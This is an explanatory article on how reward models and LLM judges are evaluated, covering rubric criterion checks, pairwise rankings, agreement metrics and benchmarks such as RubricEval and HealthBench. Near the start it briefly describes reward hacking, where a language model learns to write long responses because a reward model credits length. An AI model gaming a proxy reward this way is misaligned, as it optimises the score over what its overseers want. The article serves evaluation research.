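# Criterion checks and pairwise rankings as tests of reward models

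## What do a criterion check and a pairwise ranking each ask of a reward model?

A reward model scores or compares a language model's responses so that a person doesn't have to read every one. It has two main uses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and developers train a reward model to predict those comparisons. They then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. In best-of-N selection, an unchanged language model generates N responses to a prompt, and the reward model picks the one to keep.

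Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls reward models proxy objectives because developers optimize for the score but want good responses. A proxy can be wrong, and training then amplifies the error. If a reward model gives credit for length itself, the language model learns to write long responses, a failure known as reward hacking. Good results on one test set may give little warning of such weaknesses. *CDRRM* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reward model INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B scored 95.1% on RewardBench, a widely used test set of response pairs, but only 44.8% on the hard part of another test set, RM-Bench, where random guessing would score 50%.

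Reward models therefore need testing themselves, against verdicts that the testers treat as correct. Two common tests are the criterion check and the pairwise ranking. In a criterion check, the judge (any model that evaluates responses, including a general language model with a suitable prompt) receives one response and one criterion, and answers yes or no to whether the response meets the criterion. In a pairwise ranking, the judge receives two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one.

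### A prompt with five constraints

Suppose a building manager asks a language model for a notice telling tenants that the water will be off. The notice must have at most 30 words, give the day and hours, advise tenants to store water beforehand, contain no exclamation marks and keep a polite tone. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) contains 842 prompts with an average of 5.38 constraints each, so five is a realistic number.

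Response A has 40 words: "Dear tenants, please note that the water will be off on Tuesday from 9 a.m. to noon while we repair the main pipe. We suggest filling a few bottles and a kettle the evening before. Thank you for your patience." Response B has 15: "No water on Tuesday, 9 a.m. to noon. Do not call the office about it."

| Criterion | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| At most 30 words | no | yes |
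| Gives the day and the hours | yes | yes |
| Advises storing water | yes | no |
| No exclamation marks | yes | yes |
| Polite tone | yes | no |
| Rubric score, equal weights | 4/5 = 0.8 | 3/5 = 0.6 |

The list of criteria is a rubric. *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) divides rubric criteria into hard rules, which are explicit requirements in the prompt, and principles, which are unstated qualities such as sound reasoning. All five criteria here are hard rules. A fuller rubric might add a principle, such as being easy for a tenant to understand at a glance.

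Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard arithmetic. For a prompt $q$, a response $y$ and a criterion $c_j$, the check returns $z_j(q,y)$, which is 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. Each criterion has a weight $w_j$, and the rubric score is the weighted share of criteria met:

$$R(q,y)=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,z_j(q,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

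Some judges return a probability that the response meets the criterion, and the formula then averages probabilities. Some rubrics also list faults and give them negative weights. Xie and colleagues replace each fault with a criterion that a response meets by avoiding that fault, and they use the absolute value of the weight, so a higher score is always better.

The weights can decide which response scores higher. Xie and colleagues give hard criteria a weight of 3 and softer ones a weight of 1 in one of their two test sets. If only the word limit has a weight of 3, A's score falls to 4/7 (0.57) and B's rises to 5/7 (0.71), so B now scores higher even though the results of all ten checks are the same.

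A pairwise judge returns only "A", "B" or, where the format allows it, "tie". Response A is courteous and useful but ten words too long. Most readers would presumably still pick it, and the verdict "A" would not record the excess length.

To check politeness, a judge needs a threshold for deciding whether B, which is curt, is also impolite. A pairwise judge doesn't need one, since A is plainly the more polite of the two, but does have to weigh A's ten surplus words against B's missing piece of advice and brusque tone. With a rubric score, whoever wrote the rubric has already made that trade-off by choosing the weights.

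### Scalar models, generative judges and rubric judges

A scalar reward model usually starts out as an ordinary language model. Developers add a small linear layer that turns the model's final internal state into a single number, and train the result on human preferences. The usual basis is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. If $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores, the probability that A beats B is

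$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\sigma(r_A-r_B),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns A's score minus B's into the probability that people prefer A. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead for A gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Training minimizes $-\log\sigma(r_c-r_r)$, where $r_c$ is the score of the response that people chose and $r_r$ is the score of the one they rejected. If people chose A, the loss is 0.31 when the model scores A one point higher and 1.31 when it scores B one point higher. The correction raises A's score relative to B's.

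Lambert points out that only differences between scores matter, since adding 100 to every score changes no probability. A score of 1.4 for the water notice therefore means that the model gives it a 73% probability of being preferred to a notice that scores 0.4. The score doesn't show that the notice is good or that it meets four criteria out of five. The standard scalar model also has no input for a separate criterion. Wen and colleagues treat dedicated reward models as suitable only for judging whole responses, and leave them out of their criterion checks.

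Even in a pairwise test, a scalar reward model scores each response separately. In the procedure described in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026), the response with the higher score wins, and an exact tie goes to response A.

A generative judge writes out its verdict, often after some reasoning. In the simplest version, a general language model receives instructions, the user's question and both responses. Lambert reprints an influential prompt of this kind, which calls for a short explanation followed by a verdict of A, B or a tie. Developers also train models specifically as judges. According to *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), scalar models dominate the standard test sets, but their scores are opaque and prone to surface bias. A written rationale is easier to inspect, but a generative judge's output varies more from run to run.

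Rubric judges work from explicit criteria. In mathematics and coding, a program can often supply the reward by verifying the final answer or running tests. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that a rubric can supply it for the many tasks that have no such check. The judge may check the criteria one by one and add up the results, as in the table above. Some rubric judges are also generative judges. The judge in *RightDiff* (2026) generates a list of differences between two responses, turns them into a rubric, evaluates each criterion and then gives a pairwise verdict.

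### An overall score is a different thing from a criterion check

An overall score is a single number for one response, such as a rating from 1 to 7 for a notice, given without separate checks. As in a criterion check, the judge evaluates one response at a time, and the literature calls both methods "pointwise". But to give an overall score, the judge must decide what matters and how much, without a list of criteria.

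Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected ratings from 1 to 7 for single responses and, separately, pairwise rankings of the same responses, both from people and from the language model GPT-3.5-Turbo. When they converted the ratings into rankings, the converted and original rankings disagreed in 58% of 500 human comparisons and 59.4% of about 42,000 comparisons by the model. Many of these disagreements may not be reversals, because a pair with equal ratings and a clear winner in the ranking also counts as a disagreement. Still, the human annotators seem to have applied different standards in the two tasks, giving denser responses higher ratings but favoring accuracy in comparisons. The experiment used overall scores, so it does not show whether five yes-or-no checks would have disagreed with the rankings as often.

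### The judge's answer, the human label and the rubric

Studies of judges differ in the form of the judge's answer, the form of the labels given by people or another model, and whether the judge's prompt includes the rubric. A judge can give yes-or-no answers or compare pairs with or without a rubric, but these differences are easy to confuse because a rubric suggests yes-or-no checks and a pair suggests a judge with no rubric.

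The judge that Liu, Xu and colleagues trained has a full rubric in its prompt and gives one verdict, A or B. In *CriterAlign* (2026), which concerns human preferences between pieces of code, the judge compares both responses on each criterion. In that paper, a pipeline that scored each response separately on each criterion and compared the equally weighted totals predicted 47.5% of preferences, while one that compared the two responses criterion by criterion predicted 61.8%. The answer format seems to matter, but it may not explain the whole gap because the two pipelines also produced their rubrics differently.

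*C2* (2026) varies the rubric but keeps the answer format pairwise for every judge. One judge has no rubric, another uses a rubric it wrote, and another uses one from a larger model.

Bansal and colleagues found that the form of the labels can change which reward model looks more useful. They ran best-of-N selection with two reward models, one trained on rankings from GPT-3.5-Turbo and the other on its ratings. When people judged the selected responses by ranking them, the ranking-trained model improved on the original language model by 11.2 percentage points and the rating-trained model by 5.3. When people rated the responses instead, the improvements were 4 and 5 points, respectively.

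| Test | Judge's answer | Form of the labels | Rubric in the prompt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | yes or no per criterion | yes or no per criterion, from GPT-4o | yes, one criterion at a time |
| Wen and colleagues, "constraint assessment" | yes or no per constraint | yes or no per constraint, from people or scripts | yes |
| Wen and colleagues, "overall assessment" | pairwise verdict or overall score | the same checks, converted into preferences | no |
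| Liu, Xu and colleagues | one pairwise verdict | one chosen and one rejected response | yes |
| *CriterAlign* | comparison on each criterion, then a verdict | human preferences | yes |

In the two rows for Wen and colleagues, the overall assessment differs from the constraint assessment in the form of the answer and also leaves out the checklist. If a judge does worse on the overall assessment, the cause could be the comparison itself or the extra work of finding the constraints in the prompt.

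### Better under constraints

The question "Which response is better?" does not specify a standard. In tests of instruction following, the standard is the prompt's requirements, not general taste. Suppose someone trims response A to 28 words by cutting "please note that", "while we repair the main pipe" and "and a kettle", so that it now meets all five constraints. A tenant might well prefer the original because it explains why the water will be off, but the trimmed version ranks higher because it meets the constraints.

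The simplest way to build such pairs is to match a fully compliant response with a partially compliant one. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2025) does this for 444 prompts with three to five constraints each. GPT-4o wrote the responses, and in each pair the chosen one meets every constraint while the rejected one breaks at least one. Wen and colleagues also allow pairs in which both responses fall short. They had 22 college students mark each response against each constraint, except where a script could do it, and then applied the Pareto dominance rule. Under this rule, one response is better only if it meets every constraint that the other meets and at least one more. The trimmed notice dominates both A and B. The rule gives no preference between A and B, because B respects the word limit and A does not. Excluding that pair is sensible, since a change of weights was enough to reverse their order.

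The general quality of the responses can still affect a criterion check. *RewardBench 2* (2025) notes that a response is meant both to answer the query and to satisfy the constraint, and that it is unclear whether a poor response that satisfies the constraint should beat a good one that does not. It therefore takes all the responses to a prompt from the same language model, so that they are of roughly similar quality. It also drops the constraints that damage the writing most, such as one that makes each word start with the next letter of the alphabet. Wen and colleagues also use a single model per prompt, and their annotators removed pairs in which the losing response was better written or the two differed greatly in style. After this review, which also removed other ambiguous cases, 71.2% of the pairs remained.

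*LIFT* (2026) raises the different problem that a check on constraints can pass a response that doesn't do the task. Suppose a polite 25-word notice announced a power cut on Tuesday from 9 a.m. to noon and suggested filling a few bottles the evening before. It would meet all five criteria in the table without telling the tenants that the water was going off. *LIFT* therefore scores content requirements as well as format requirements, which would mean adding a sixth criterion for the water notice.

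## How are criterion checks scored against expert labels?

Testers score a judge on criterion checks that people such as physicians, lawyers or hired annotators have already answered. Those people's verdicts are the expert labels. In RubricEval, a test set discussed below, other language models supplied the labels instead.

### Two judges with the same accuracy

If experts mark the criterion as met in 75 of 100 checks and as not met in the other 25, a judge can reach 75% accuracy without reading anything by answering "met" every time. A judge that recognizes 54 of the 75 met criteria and 21 of the 25 unmet ones also gets 75 answers right, so it has the same accuracy.

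To tell them apart, testers sort the answers into four groups. The second judge has 54 true positives (TP, where the judge and experts both label the criterion "met"), 21 true negatives (TN, where both label it "not met"), 4 false positives (FP, where only the judge labels it "met") and 21 false negatives (FN, where only the experts label it "met").

Recall is the share of one kind of case that the judge recognizes: 54/75, or 0.72, for met criteria and 21/25, or 0.84, for unmet ones. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two recalls, here 0.78:

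$$\text{balanced accuracy}=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FN}+\frac{TN}{TN+FP}\right)$$

Precision is the share of the judge's verdicts of one kind that are right, such as 54 of its 58 "met" verdicts. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either of them is low. Each class has its own F1, and macro-F1 is the average of the two:

$$F1_{\text{met}}=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN},\qquad F1_{\text{not met}}=\frac{2\,TN}{2\,TN+FP+FN}$$

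Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond chance. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) gives the usual formula:

$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the share of cases on which the raters agree, and $P_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each gave "met" verdicts at random, at their own usual rate. The second judge marks 58% of cases "met" and the experts mark 75%, so $P_e$ is 0.75 × 0.58 + 0.25 × 0.42 = 0.54, and kappa is (0.75 − 0.54)/(1 − 0.54) = 0.46. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement.

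| Measure | Always "met" | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| F1 on "met" | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| F1 on "not met" | 0 | 0.63 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.43 | 0.72 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.46 |

F1 on "met" is misleading here because it gives the judge that reads nothing the higher score. The proportions are realistic. In the physician labels for HealthBench, a medical test set discussed below, 77.0% of verdicts are "met".

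Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Balanced Accuracy* that balanced accuracy is the best single measure for choosing a judge, because it doesn't change with the proportion of met criteria and it shows how much of a real difference between models the judge preserves. Suppose one language model meets 80% of its criteria and another meets 70%. A judge that marks 72% of met criteria and 16% of unmet ones as "met" reports rates of 60.8% and 55.2%, a gap of 5.6 points instead of 10. In general, the reported gap equals the true gap multiplied by Youden's J, which is recall on "met" plus recall on "not met" minus 1. Balanced accuracy is (J + 1)/2. A judge that always says "met" has a J of 0 and reports no gap.

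In one case, two judges looked for safety violations in 1,000 responses, of which 83 (8.3%) contained one. Judge A caught 63 of the violations (76%) and raised 133 false alarms, while judge B caught 47 (57%) and raised 69. B scores higher on accuracy (0.90 against 0.85) and macro-F1 (0.71 against 0.68), but A scores higher on balanced accuracy (0.81 against 0.75). A is the better choice for comparing models. Someone who blocked every flagged response might still prefer B, because they would block fewer responses that contained no violation.

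Collot and colleagues also object to kappa because it can fall toward zero when one label is rare, even for a judge that does well on the rare label. *AdversaBench* (2026) traces this paradox to work by Feinstein and Cicchetti in 1990. *SCICONVBENCH* (2026), which uses yes-or-no metrics to score conversations about scientific problems, provides an example. On whether a model stayed consistent with earlier turns, one judge matched the human label in 83.8% of 80 cases, yet kappa was 0.20. On a metric with more evenly spread labels, the same judge's agreement was lower, at 71.2%, but kappa was 0.47. The kappa of 0.20 implies a chance agreement of about 80%, which leaves little room to do better. The sample is also small, and the 95% interval for the 0.20 estimate runs from 0.00 to 0.46.

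Another objection to kappa is that correcting for chance is pointless when the truth is known. That is fair for a word count, but for most criteria the truth is whatever the experts decided. Kappa also treats both raters alike, so testers can use it to compare two experts with each other as well as a judge with an expert.

### How often experts agree with one another

In *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) had finance and law professionals write 1,100 tasks with 10 to 30 weighted criteria each. The professionals were asked to write criteria that each covered only one point and were objective enough for most readers to agree on a verdict. For 101 of the tasks, two experts checked responses from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 against every criterion. The experts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.589 and a macro-F1 of 0.813. When GPT-4.1 did the same checks, it reached an average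 kappa of 0.605 and a macro-F1 of 0.802 with the two experts. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored somewhat lower, at 0.535 and 0.765.

A judge can agree with experts more often than the experts agree with each other. Suppose each expert independently gives the wrong verdict in 10% of checks. Two experts then agree in 82% of checks (both right in 81%, both wrong in 1%), while a perfect judge agrees with each expert in 90%. A judge that agrees with experts about as often as they agree with each other is about as reliable as one expert, provided that its errors are independent of theirs.

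In *LexRubric* (2026), Qwen3.6-27B, used as a judge, agreed with three legal experts on 79.36% of criterion checks on average, with a kappa of 0.589.

The largest set of expert labels comes from medicine. HealthBench pairs health conversations with physician-written criteria, and 186 physicians gave 60,896 "met" or "not met" verdicts on 29,511 combinations of conversation, response and criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that physicians disagreed on 22.5% of these combinations, most of which had only two graders. GPT-4.1 reached a macro-F1 of 0.709 against the physicians' verdicts. Agreement ranged from 55% to 75%, both between physicians and between the model and physicians.

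Differences between physicians, such as how strict or lenient they are, account for only 2.4% of the variance in the verdicts. Differences between criteria account for 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% is specific to the particular case. Removing the verdicts of seven outlying physicians lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. When a conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, the odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times those for conversations with no uncertainty. Genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Better prompts might therefore remove some of the disagreement, although missing context and ambiguity explain only about 3% of the variance.

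When experts disagree this often, a judge's agreement score depends on how testers combine the experts' verdicts. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review that covers several judging formats, cites a judge that agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases but with the majority of experts in only 51%.

Agreement between judges and experts also depends on the number of grades. *RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents 2,593 criteria for 101 research tasks. Nine expert annotators graded 303 long reports, marking criteria as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. Macro-F1 between the annotators and three judges (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) was 0.53 to 0.57. Counting "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied" raised it to 0.72 to 0.76.

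They conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to tell responses apart. The rise of about 20 points supports this less than it seems to, because merging two grades erases every disagreement between them and makes guessing more successful. With evenly spread labels, a random guesser has a macro-F1 of about 0.33 on three grades and 0.5 on two. A yes-or-no check is easier to agree on partly because it records less. In the water notice example, the 40-word Response A fails a 30-word limit just as a 400-word notice would.

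### How RubricEval chose its easy and hard cases

*RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of 3,486 criterion checks on instruction following. The instructions and criteria come from existing test sets, in which people had written or verified the criteria. Some instructions contain several constraints, some have conditions or a required sequence, some come mid-conversation, and some include a system prompt, which sets the model's role or rules. For each instruction, a language model drawn at random from a pool of nine wrote the response. The responses contain no planted errors, so the failures are ones that models actually make.

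Four judges (Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4.1) then evaluated each response. They first checked the whole list of criteria in one call, and Pan and colleagues discarded every criterion on which all four agreed. The judges then checked each remaining criterion separately and gave reasons. If they now agreed, the check went into the easy set with their shared verdict as its label. If they still disagreed, two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, read the four judges' reasons and gave their own verdicts. If these two agreed, the check went into the hard set with their verdict as its label. Otherwise, Pan and colleagues discarded it. This left 2,034 easy checks and 1,452 hard ones, all on criteria that the judges had disputed at first.

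Pan and colleagues developed this procedure on 506 checks with human labels. When the four judges agreed, they matched the human label in 96.6% of cases. When they disagreed, a majority vote matched it in only 69.5% of cases and o3 alone in 79.9%. The two reasoning models matched it in 85.4% of the disputed cases where they agreed with each other. Such disputes seem difficult for any single judge. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026), a person settled 378 disputes among six judges about citations. The individual judges matched that person's label in 38% to 85% of cases on whether a source was relevant, and in 43% to 67% on whether it supported the claim.

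As a final test of the labels, two annotators checked a random sample of 160 from both sets and agreed with 85.0% of them (kappa 0.702). A judge that always matched the annotators would therefore score only around 85% against these labels.

Pan and colleagues ran four judges on both sets, with these balanced accuracies:

| Judge | Easy set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.4% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 89.9% | 63.9% |
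| o3-mini | 87.2% | 70.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 89.6% | 75.9% |

GPT-4o, which has been used as the judge in many instruction-following tests, does little better on the hard set than random guessing, which gives 50%.

That figure covers only the hard set, the roughly 7% of their 20,685 criteria that Pan and colleagues selected because judges disagreed on them, so it doesn't describe GPT-4o's ordinary criterion checks. The selection is especially unfair to the four labeling judges whose disagreement defined the set. At most three of them could be right on any hard check, so their average balanced accuracy on those verdicts could not exceed 75%. Pan and colleagues still tested GPT-4.1 (63.1%), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (55.7%) and a DeepSeek-V3.2 model (59.2%) on the hard set.

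The selection helps o3, which scored highest on the hard set at 84.8%, because every label there is a verdict o3 had given after reading the other judges' reasons. DeepSeek-R1 had the same advantage but scored only 73.6%. Gemini 3 Pro had no part in the labeling, so its score of 83.0% is probably better evidence that a model can handle these cases. GPT-4o had no part in it either, though it may share weaknesses with GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model.

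*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tests LLM judges on 2,458 criterion checks of long research reports and the logs of coding agents, which average about 49,000 tokens (word fragments). Two groups of people labeled every check independently, agreed on 90.4% (kappa 0.808) and then settled the rest. Against the final labels, the human labelers averaged a balanced accuracy of 94.5% on the reports and 90.5% on the coding logs. The best LLM judges came close, with 94.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on the reports and 89.4% for GPT-5.4 on the logs.

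Newer models only partly explain these better results. The judge gpt-oss-120b was used in both tests, with a balanced accuracy of 88.9% on the research reports and 77.1% on the coding logs, against 89.6% and 75.9% on RubricEval's easy and hard sets. The choice of cases can change the same judge's score by more than 10 points. Peng and colleagues also removed criteria that depended on taste, that combined several conditions, or that could not be verified from the evidence, which would have made the remaining cases easier to agree on.

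### One criterion per call or the whole list

A judge can check each criterion in a separate call or work through the whole rubric in one. Pan and colleagues compared the two methods on a sample of their cases. With the judge giving its reasons first, GPT-4.1 reached a balanced accuracy of 82.2% with one criterion per call and 70.4% with the whole list, and Qwen2.5-32B reached 77.4% and 69.9%. Without reasons, all four figures were 7 to 9 points lower. The difference between the methods was larger on the easy set:

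| Judge, giving reasons | Set | One criterion per call | Whole list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | easy | 95.7% | 79.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | hard | 63.2% | 59.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | easy | 88.0% | 77.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | hard | 62.8% | 57.6% |

Pan and colleagues suggest that a judge checking many criteria at once is more likely to overlook some, but their way of choosing cases probably exaggerates the effect. They discarded every criterion on which the four labeling judges agreed when working through the whole list, and took the easy labels from verdicts given one criterion at a time. GPT-4.1 was one of those judges, so its 95.7% partly measures whether it repeats its own earlier answers. Qwen2.5-32B was not one of them, and its gap on the easy set is 11 points instead of 16.

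Other evidence supports the same conclusion without depending on these labels. Pan and colleagues had GPT-4o, Qwen3-235B and GPT-5.1 judge the same model's responses on another test set, CFBench. When the judges checked the whole list of criteria at once and gave no reasons, the model's score ranged from 55% to 80% depending on the judge. When they checked one criterion per call and gave reasons, it ranged from 62% to 74%. Peng and colleagues, who used human labels throughout, also found that checking several criteria in one call saves money but reduces accuracy.

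Checking the water notice's five criteria separately takes five calls per response. A reward model may have to score a great many responses during reinforcement learning, so the compute required is not trivial.

### Agreement among judges is weak evidence

Human labels are expensive, so developers sometimes measure a judge's consistency instead, most simply by running it repeatedly on the same criteria. *Rubricon* (2026) reports that GPT-5 mini gave the same verdict on 97.2% of criteria across eight runs, with a kappa of 0.943. High consistency doesn't show that the verdicts are correct, because a judge that always says "met" would be 100% consistent.

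Agreement between different judges is stronger evidence only to the extent that they make different mistakes. While testing their setup for *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) found two judges that made the same mistake. One HealthBench criterion is met only if the response does not ask the user for more information. Han and Kim wrote a bad response that did nothing except ask for more information. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that the response failed the criterion, but then returned the verdict "met". GPT-6 Luna, from a different developer, also returned "met". Both judges may have been wrong because the criterion is phrased as a negative.

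Their main experiment tested whether developers can repair a rubric by making judges agree. Five judges applied each rubric, and a language model without access to human labels rewrote the clauses on which they disagreed most. On SummEval, a set of news summaries with scores from 1 to 5, the judges' agreement rose from 0.577 to 0.646 on Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa that handles more than two raters. Rewriting other clauses chosen at random had almost no effect, so disagreement did identify the clauses that the judges read differently. Yet agreement with the human experts did not detectably change. Han and Kim attribute this to vague clauses having several possible readings, with nothing to indicate to the rewriting model which one the experts had in mind.

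SummEval uses overall scores for aspects such as coherence, not criterion checks. HealthBench uses yes-or-no criteria, but rewriting them didn't raise the judges' agreement with physicians. Macro-F1 against the physician majority fell by 0.023, which was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. This was a weak test for criterion checks because the rewriting changed only five of the 34 criteria, which covered 15% of the test cases.

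Agreement between judges may be more informative when the criterion is easier to verify. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared five LLM judges with three human raters on 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages, mostly using rating scales. The judges' scores for how acceptable the language was correlated with one another about as strongly as the humans' did (0.356 and 0.357), but the correlation between judges and humans was only 0.207. Judges and humans correlated at 0.418 on whether the answer satisfied verifiable constraints, not far below the 0.474 between humans. If the same holds for yes-or-no checks, agreement between two judges is better evidence that they are right about a word limit than about a polite tone.

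In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested how often different judges make the same mistake. They compared three language models with two "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no explanation. From each of seven sets of ratings with ordered levels, they took the 12 errors about which the decision model Jev was most confident, 84 in all. The language models gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 96.0% of their verdicts on these items. If the errors were independent, the expected figure would be 50.3%, which allows for any general tendency to rate too low. For the other decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

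Some of these "errors" may be defensible readings. Of Jev's 72 confident errors on items with several human raters, 62 were on items where the raters disagreed with each other. The raters may also have followed conventions that the judges' instructions left out. Taking the median verdict of a panel of judges never clearly improved on the most accurate single judge.

There is less evidence for criterion checks themselves, but it is similar. On HealthBench, the language models repeated 44.4% of the Decider's most confident errors, compared with the 24.8% expected if their errors were independent. Agreement can also be a good sign, at least for instruction following, since Pan and colleagues' four judges were 96.6% accurate when unanimous. Pan and colleagues could establish this only because they had human labels for the same cases.

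## How are pairwise rankings scored, and where do their labels come from?

Testers usually score pairwise rankings by pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the judge picks the response that the label prefers. For a model that gives each response a score $r$, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, write it as

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(q,\,y_c,\,y_r)\in D}\mathbb{1}\left[r(q,y_c)>r(q,y_r)\right]$$

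Here $D$ is the set of labeled pairs, $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ is the rejected one. The bracket counts as 1 when the chosen response scores higher and as 0 otherwise. Random guessing gives 50% accuracy. If testers place the chosen response first in half the pairs, always answering "A" also gives 50%, so pairwise accuracy doesn't reward a fixed answer the way plain accuracy on criterion checks does.

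The formula doesn't account for how far apart the scores are. Liu and colleagues give one reward model's scores for three answers about Schrödinger's cat. The correct answer, which mentions superposition, scored 4.48. The same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition" scored 4.47, and a longer version of the wrong answer scored 4.66. The model gets full credit for scoring the correct answer 0.01 above the short wrong one, and no credit for scoring it below the long one.

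### How the treatment of ties changes the score

The formula uses a strict inequality, so a tie counts as an error. Scalar models rarely tie, but generative judges that rate responses from 1 to 10 often do.

Suppose the labels rank five water notices from notice 1 (the best) to notice 5 (the worst), which makes ten pairs. A judge rates the notices 8, 9, 6, 6 and 6, in that order. It orders six pairs correctly, because it rates notices 1 and 2 above the other three. It gets one pair wrong by rating notice 2 above notice 1, and it ties the three pairs among notices 3, 4 and 5.

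| Scoring rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count a tie as an error | 6/10 | 60% |
| Give half credit for a tie | (6 + 1.5)/10 | 75% |
| Leave ties out | 6/7 | 86% |
| Kendall's tau-b | (6 − 1)/√(7 × 10) | 0.60 |
| Ask only for the best notice | picks notice 2 | 0% |

Giving half credit for a tie matches the score the judge would get on average by guessing. Leaving ties out is more generous, because a judge can then raise its score by calling hard pairs ties.

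Kendall's tau-b measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 for a complete reversal to 1 for the same order. If the labels contain no ties, and the judge orders $C$ pairs correctly, $D$ pairs wrongly and ties on $T$, then

$$\tau_b=\frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(C+D)(C+D+T)}}$$

Without ties, tau-b is twice the pairwise accuracy minus 1, so a value of 0.6 means the judge orders 80% of pairs correctly. With ties, tau-b falls between the values given by the half-credit rule and the rule that leaves ties out. In the example, those values are 0.50 and 0.71 after doubling each rule's accuracy and subtracting 1.

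Wen and colleagues use tau-b because common reinforcement learning methods compare many responses to the same prompt, so the order of all the responses matters, not only which one is best. Some of their judges compare pairs of responses instead of rating each one. For these judges, Wen and colleagues run every possible comparison, convert the wins and losses into Elo ratings, the system used for chess players, and rank the responses by rating.

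### Presenting each pair in both orders

A generative judge reads one response before the other, and the order can affect its verdict. Testers can shuffle the positions, as Wen and colleagues do, or run each pair in both orders. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) run both orders and average the results in *LEGALREWARDBENCH*, a test set of answers to legal questions. Scalar models don't need these precautions because they score each response separately.

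The averaging rule treats a reversal as a tie with half credit. Suppose a judge picks the labeled response in both orders for six pairs out of ten, picks the other response both times for one pair, and reverses itself on three. The scores then match the first three rows of the table: 60% if reversals count as errors, 75% with averaging, and 86% if testers drop the reversals. Running each pair only once, in a random order, would give 75% on average, but the score could fall anywhere from 60% to 90% depending on the orders drawn.

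Counting reversals as errors also lowers the chance level. A judge that guesses at random each time is right in both orders for 25% of pairs, and one that always picks the first response scores 0%. Under averaging, both judges would get 50%, so a score of 60% is further above chance when reversals count as errors.

### One good response against several bad ones

In most of *RewardBench 2*, the judge must pick the one good response from four. Guessing is right 25% of the time, compared with 50% for pairs, which leaves more room between chance and a perfect score. The task is also harder than a single comparison because the good response must score higher than all three others. If its errors were independent, a judge that is right on 91% of pairs would pick the good response only 75% of the time (0.91 × 0.91 × 0.91). The errors probably tend to occur together, since all three comparisons involve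 the same good response, so the real figure would be somewhat higher.

*RewardBench 2* tests general language models as judges in two ways. In one, the model sees all four responses and picks the best. In the other, it gives each response an overall score from 1 to 10 without seeing the rest. When the good response shares the top score with one other, the model earns 0.5 credit, falling to 0.33 with two others and 0.25 with three. The published table gives each model's better result, so it mixes comparisons with overall scores. Neither method uses criterion checks.

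### Where the labels come from

Labels for pairs in which one response is "better under constraints" come from code, people's direct preferences, rubric scores or Pareto dominance. The labeling method also determines which pairs are included in the test.

Code can label a response when checking the constraint only requires counting or matching text. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test set called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). Its instruction-following part has 512 prompts from IFEval, a test whose constraints a script can check. For each prompt, one language model wrote 32 responses and the script marked each as correct or incorrect. Frick and colleagues dropped prompts with less than 10% correct responses, where a pass may be luck, and prompts with more than 90%, which are too easy. They then drew five pairs per prompt, each with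 one correct and one incorrect response.

These pairs are hard to judge because style gives few clues about which response is correct. Both responses come from the same model, and it was not prompted to make the errors. In 2024 no judge that Frick and colleagues tested scored above 64% on them, although the best reached 86% on pairs of answers to math problems. The method never pairs two incorrect responses, even if one breaks a single constraint and the other breaks three.

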